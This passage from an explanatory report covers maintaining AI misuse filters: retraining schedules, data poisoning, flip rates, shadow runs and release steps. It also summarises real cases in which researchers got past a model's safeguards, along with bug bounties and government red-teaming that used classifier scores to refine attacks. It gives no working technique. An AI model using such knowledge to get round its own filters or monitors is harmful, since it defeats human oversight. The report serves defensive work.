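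Including old examples in the training data counteracts this, because if one training step raises a harmless item's score, a later step on that item lowers it again. Piet and colleagues kept all their earlier data for cumulative training, but they note that the training set grows every week.

Engineers can also limit how much of the filter they change. *AdaptiveGuard* updates only a small set of added weights. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate filter for each new threat and leaving the existing ones alone. Only the router, which decides which filter checks an item, has to change. This protects the old filters, but the new filter can't catch a threat that the router mistakenly sends elsewhere.

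Fine-tuning doesn't always cause severe forgetting. After Sandoval and Topcu's fine-tuning, the classifier was newly wrong on 4 to 8 of 1,290 older items and newly right on 3 to 8 others. That was a small update in a single episode, so larger updates could cause more forgetting.

Bad training data is a second risk, especially when nobody checks it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches public datasets for new jailbreaks at a chosen interval, such as every week or month, and stores them as examples without human review. The filter uses a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, so someone who published a popular dataset might influence what it blocks. In the study of paid workers on Weibo, false labels in the training data mainly increased wrong flags on ordinary users.

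The filter's decisions also affect which labels are available. When an input filter blocks a request, the watched model never answers it, so there is no complete exchange for a reviewer to judge. If engineers train only on traffic that passed, they lose most of the harmful examples. Suppose a phrase appears in 50 harmful exchanges and 10 harmless ones, and the filter blocks 48 of the harmful ones. The training data then contains only 2 harmful examples of the phrase and at most 10 harmless ones.

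| Exchanges with the phrase | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Passed traffic only | 2 | 10 | 17% |

A filter retrained on the second row would learn that the phrase is usually innocent and would start passing the requests that the old filter blocked. Engineers can avoid this by storing blocked requests, labelling a sample of them and including the sample in the training data. For an output filter, they may also have to run some blocked requests through the model offline, without showing anyone the answers.

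### How often to retrain

Retraining too often wastes money, while retraining too rarely lets errors accumulate. A simple formula balances the two. Let C be the cost of one retraining, including labels and testing. Assume that errors caused by ageing cost nothing immediately after retraining, and that their daily cost then grows by k each day. After t days the daily loss is kt, so the total loss over an interval of T days is

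∫ kt dt, from 0 to T = kT²/2

Adding the cost of retraining and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

average daily cost = C/T + kT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second term rises. The average is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−C/T² + k/2 = 0, so T = √(2C/k)

If C is 10,000 dollars and k is 200, then T = √(20,000/200) = 10 days. The table compares this interval with a shorter and a longer one.

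| Interval | Retraining, per day | Ageing errors, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 10 days | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 days | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one adds only 25% to the total. Since T depends on the square root of k, an estimate of k can be wrong by a factor of four and still give a reasonable schedule.

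The figures from *JailbreaksOverTime* illustrate how to estimate k. A miss rate that rises from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months grows by about 0.02 percentage points a day. On a service that receives 100 harmful exchanges a day, the number missed per day therefore rises by about 0.02 each day. If each miss costs $1,000, k is about 20, and with C = 10,000 the best interval is about 32 days. The hardest part is deciding what a miss costs, and no figure would be credible for a miss involving a biological weapon.

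The estimate should count errors on what users actually send. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures an old model by its expected loss on the queries it receives. That loss can change when the queries change, even if the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't.

The linear assumption fails in several common situations. For example, after a sudden change, such as the replacement of the watched model, the loss jumps instead of growing steadily. If it jumps to $2,000 a day and stays there, waiting five days costs as much as retraining, so engineers shouldn't wait for the scheduled date. Once they fix the problem, retraining again doesn't help until something else changes.

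Losses can also accelerate when people copy an attack. Suppose the daily loss is $100 on the first day and doubles every day. Someone who saw only the first two days might assume that it grows by $100 a day and use the formula to schedule retraining after 14 days. The total loss would exceed the $10,000 cost of retraining on the seventh day and reach about $1.6 million by the fourteenth.

If the loss levels off instead, frequent retraining may never be worth its cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) uses bounds on a model's performance to derive upper limits on the useful number of retrainings. In a simple case, if errors caused by the model's ageing cost at most $500 a day, they cost at most $45,000 over 90 days, so five or more retrainings at $10,000 each would cost more than they could save.

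Finally, a new filter takes time to train and deploy. If it goes into service L days after engineers collect its data, the average daily cost becomes

C/T + kT/2 + kL

The best interval is still √(2C/k), but each day of delay adds k to the average daily cost. With k = 200, a three-day delay adds $600 a day. If the delay L is longer than the interval T, a team that can work on only one update at a time can't keep to the schedule.

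### Schedules and alarms

A deployer can also wait for an alarm before retraining. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares this approach with a fixed schedule in simulations where each policy could retrain a simple linear classifier only a limited number of times. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a fixed threshold, and the other when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the average error. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the drift began.

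| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best under sudden and gradual change. The error-rate alarm used most of its allowance on random fluctuations before the drift, and ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change. When two conditions alternated, the alarms did better than the schedule, which matched the changes only by luck, but the difference could be due to chance.

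Delays also reduced the number of updates. In one setting, Dasari scheduled a retraining every 500 items, but each took 520 items to finish, so every second one was skipped and the total fell from 20 to about 10.

These results don't transfer directly to safety filters. The classifier received the correct label immediately after every prediction, while a deployed filter gets few labels, and those arrive late. Late labels and rare harm would probably both make the error-based alarms worse. On a dataset where 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, ADWIN used up its allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Harm on the example service is 350 times rarer than fraud was in that dataset.

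However, the strict limit on retraining penalised false alarms heavily. A team that had used up its retraining allowance could normally ask for more money after a serious attack.

Dasari also tested a classifier that updated itself after every labelled item. For that classifier, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining. This approach is impractical for most filters because it needs a steady supply of correct labels. Using the filter's own verdicts as labels would be self-training, with the same risk of reinforcing mistakes.

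Dasari suggests combining a regular schedule with extra retraining after alarms, but did not test the combination. False alarms are a reason to treat cheap and expensive repairs differently. If checking and resetting a threshold costs $100, a deployer can afford to do it after every alarm, even if nine out of ten are false. If a full retraining costs $10,000, retraining after every alarm would cost $100,000 for each real problem found, so the deployer should first have enough traffic labeled to confirm that the filter has got worse.

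## How is an updated filter tested and released?

An update that fixes one fault can introduce others, so a team needs evidence that the new filter is better before it replaces the old one. A careful release of a hybrid filter has six steps:

1. Give the classifier, threshold, rules and written policy a single version number.
2. Test that version on recent labelled data, all of it newer than the training data.
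3. Test it on a fixed regression set, which contains the same labelled items every time, and on past failures.
4. Run it in shadow on live traffic.
5. Let it make decisions for a small share of users, then for everyone.
6. Keep the old version ready to restore.

The parts share a version number because, if only the classifier is replaced, the threshold and any rule that uses the classifier's scores may no longer suit it. A probe's record should also name the version of the watched model whose activations it reads. With a complete record, the team can restore last month's filter exactly or reproduce a decision a user has appealed.

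The recent data show how well the filter handles current traffic. The regression set lets the team compare versions, although it becomes less like live traffic every month. Engineers usually train the filter on past failures, so it may pass a test on them by recognising the exact examples. The team should therefore keep some variations of each failure out of training and use them for testing.

### Updates that break what used to work

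A filter can become more accurate on average while making mistakes that the old version didn't make. *Positive-Congruent Training* calls each of these mistakes a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as follows in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020):

negative flip rate = (items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

The positive flip rate is the share of items that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so two updates with very different flip rates can have the same accuracy. Suppose the old filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful test items, and engineers have two candidates to replace it.

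| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly caught | 40 | 90 |
| Newly missed | 10 | 60 |
| Caught in total | 930 | 930 |
| Negative flip rate | 1% | 6% |

Both updates raise recall from 90% to 93%, but B lets through six times as many items that the old filter blocked. The evidence that B is an improvement is also weaker. If an update made no real difference, the gap between the number of newly caught items and the number of newly missed items would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. The gap of 30 is 4.2 standard deviations for A (30/√50) and 2.4 for B (30/√150).

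*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measured these reversals in four malware detectors, using three datasets and five update methods. After some updates, a detector missed 3% to 6% of the malware it had previously caught. The methods were designed for teams that can't retrain on all their old data, so a team that can would probably see fewer reversals. It would still see some, since two models can disagree this way even if they differ only in their random starting values, according to evidence cited in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021).

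Engineers can reduce reversals by adding a penalty to the training loss. For a filter with one score, the penalty on each item is

penalty = w × ½ × (new score − old score)²

The weight w is larger for items the old filter got right. Suppose w is 5 for those items and 1 for the others. When an item's score falls from 3 to 1, the penalty is 10 if the old verdict was correct and 2 if it was wrong. Ghiani and colleagues report that this kind of penalty cut reversals by up to half, in most cases with little loss of detection. After a policy change, engineers have to judge the old verdicts against the new labels, or the penalty will preserve decisions that the new policy was meant to reverse.

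A new filter may also catch a past attack but miss a slightly altered version that the old filter caught, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes as a separate kind of regression. The test set should therefore include altered versions of old attacks.

The content of the reversals is more informative than their number. If 50 of B's 60 new misses concern the same kind of harm, the team should delay the release even though average recall has improved. The team can keep a rule for any item that must never get through again. Ghiani and colleagues note that antivirus products use fixed signatures for the same reason, although small changes to the malware defeat them.

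### How much traffic does a shadow run need?

In a shadow run, the new filter scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way. If flags are independent, their number varies by about its square root, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the expected number, is

relative uncertainty ≈ 1.96 / √(expected flags)

One million exchanges should produce about 500 flags, which gives 1.96/√500, or about 9%.

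| Exchanges | Expected flags at 0.05% | Usual range (95%) | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 to 10 | about 90% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 36 to 64 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 456 to 544 | 9% |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,861 to 5,139 | 3% |

A run of 10,000 exchanges is too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. The usual range would be 1 to 10 flags at the lower rate and 4 to 17 at the higher rate, and these ranges overlap heavily.

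Real flags are not fully independent, because one person may send several similar requests. If flags tend to arrive in groups of five, 500 of them provide only about as much information as 100 independent flags, and the uncertainty rises from 9% to 20%. A run should also cover at least a full week, because people use a chatbot differently at weekends.

Running the old and new filters on the same exchanges makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old filter flags 500 of a million exchanges, the new one flags 550, and 450 of those exchanges are flagged by both. The new filter adds 100 flags and removes 50. The difference of 50 has a standard deviation of about 12 (√150), so it is very unlikely to be chance. If each filter had scored a different million exchanges, the standard deviation would be about 32 (√1,050), and the same difference could easily be chance. Reviewers also have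 only 150 disagreements to read, including those where the update would newly block a harmless user.

### What a shadow run leaves out

A low flag rate isn't evidence that a filter catches harm:

flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If all the traffic is harmless, prevalence is zero and the true-positive rate has no effect on the number of flags. When harm is rare, it has almost no effect. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. A filter that catches 95 of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.04% produces about 495 flags, while one that catches none and has a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces about 500.

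Reviewers could tell these filters apart by reading the flagged exchanges, but they wouldn't know how much harm each filter had missed. Auditing the traffic each filter passed helps, but it requires many labels. To measure detection, a team therefore needs labelled harmful examples or people who try to defeat the filter. Cunningham and colleagues used red-teamers for this, separately from their shadow run.

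A shadow run also can't show how people react to the new filter, because it doesn't block anyone. And if the old filter stops an answer, the new one can't be tested on the rest. The next step is to let the new filter make real decisions for perhaps 1% of users. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that is 10,000 a day and about five flags, too few to measure the flag rate. But the team can check whether blocked users see the right message, whether answers slow down, and whether people appeal. The team should keep each account on one version, so that the same question doesn't get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

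Before this step, the team should write down what would make it restore the old version, such as a doubling of appeals or any rise in empty scores. Restoring the old version also brings back the fault that the update fixed, so any temporary rule against that fault should stay active. If the developer has since replaced the watched model, the old probe may not work on the new one, and the team would have to restore the old model too.

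The team also has to check that the filter is running everywhere it should be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this gap, but a team can look for others like it by comparing the number of exchanges served with the number the filter scored, for each product and group of users.

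### One incident, from report to retired rule

Suppose a researcher reports that a prompt shared on a forum gets a chatbot to write fake parcel-delivery messages asking for card details. Each step in updating the filter has an owner and a test.

| Day | Step | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, morning | Confirm the report | On-call analyst | The prompt works in 18 of 20 attempts |
| 0, afternoon | Add a temporary rule against a distinctive sentence in the prompt | Rules team | The rule stops 20 of 20 attempts and matches 61 harmful and 2 harmless exchanges from the past week |
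| 1–4 | Retrain the classifier | Classifier team | With the rule off, it catches 188 of 200 new variations, up from 30 |
| 5–11 | Run in shadow | Release manager | Reviewers read every exchange on which the two versions disagree |
| 12–16 | Release to 1% of users, then everyone | Release manager | None of the conditions for restoring the old version occurs |
| 17–46 | Compare the classifier with the rule | Rules team | The classifier flags all 60 new exchanges that match the rule |
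| 47 | Retire the rule | Rules team | The filter still blocks the original prompt |

The classifier team switches the rule off during its test because the rule could hide the classifier's misses. Red-teamers write the 200 variations, and none of them goes into the training data. The team also runs the regression set. If the new classifier misses fake bank letters that the old one caught, the team adds examples of them and retrains it. During the shadow run, reviewers look especially for genuine delivery companies that the new version would block.

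The rule keeps blocking during the 30-day comparison, so the test doesn't expose anyone to harm. The software records what the classifier would have decided on each match. If the classifier flags all 60 matches, its miss rate on such exchanges is probably below 5%, by the 3/n rule from earlier sections. If it misses any, the blocking rule stays. After the rule is removed, the original prompt and its variations are added to the set of past failures that every later version must block.

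### A real incident: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an incident that began when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier against the reported technique and restored access on 1 July.

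Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It doesn't give the number of test cases, the old classifier's block rate on them, or the size of the increase in false flags. The 99% applies to one known technique, so it isn't an estimate of the classifier's overall true-positive rate.

Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's post, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the post includes no figures from CAISI. Anthropic also argues that the original bypass was minor, because less capable models could do the same work.

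After the incident, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The company promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A common scale would help a team decide whether to write a rule the same day a report arrives or wait for the next scheduled update.

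### Commitments to fix and test safeguards

Much of the public record on updating AI safeguards comes from Anthropic, and outsiders have not checked most of its figures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The company aimed to strengthen its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks within "days to weeks", depending on the threat. Its policy at the time required it to show that it could find and fix such problems before they meaningfully increased an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working within acceptable risk. These standards are useful, but Anthropic set them and judged whether it met them.

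Developers also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, and the company planned to continue the bounty after launch. A reporting channel that opened after the Fable 5 incident accepts submissions from anyone but pays nothing. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, praises the channel's openness but criticises its restriction to cybersecurity, and reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Without such a channel, a company may not learn of a bypass until it has spread.

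Government testers can examine a filter more closely than most bounty hunters can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave these testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks, and that repeated testing uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. UK AISI has published a template of questions for evaluating safeguards against misuse, based partly on tests it ran after models had launched. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to set up a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and deciding how to respond.

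Some updates correct excessive blocking. Anthropic says that before it released the less restrictive biology filter for Fable 5, it consulted internal and external experts on the new policy and verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. It published no detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the update also let more harmful requests through.

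Users can report wrong blocks only if they know about them. Anthropic initially hid a safeguard in Fable 5 that restricted work on developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026). It also warned that users might see more false positives while it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

Anthropic has since added a monitor in which Claude writes a hidden assessment, after each response, of whether the conversation involved harmful activity. The assessments are for later review and never block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, by the company's figures for Fable 5, the monitor identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with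 a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so the monitor's true-positive rate could be lower if both miss the same harm.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties, which are mandatory whether or not a company signs the code. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

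The code doesn't require a filter. It lists monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs as one example of a safety measure, and a company may choose others. But signatories commit to keeping suitable measures in place throughout a model's life, and those measures must be robust enough against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Several other commitments affect how a company maintains a filter:

- It must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because its safeguards have become much less effective.
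- It must monitor the model after launch. User feedback and bug bounties are among the suggested methods.
- It must update its report to the EU's AI Office if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months.
- Each updated report must have a version number, a date and a list of changes with the reasons for them.
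- It must assign clear responsibility for managing the risks, from the board to operational teams.

The code sets no maximum error rate and no deadline for repairing a weakened filter. A company that relaxes a filter may have to update its report if it relied on the stricter version to argue that the risk was acceptable. The code applies to the model's provider, so these commitments don't cover a bank that puts its own filter on someone else's model.

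The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* includes a "secure maintenance" phase, but the code is also voluntary.
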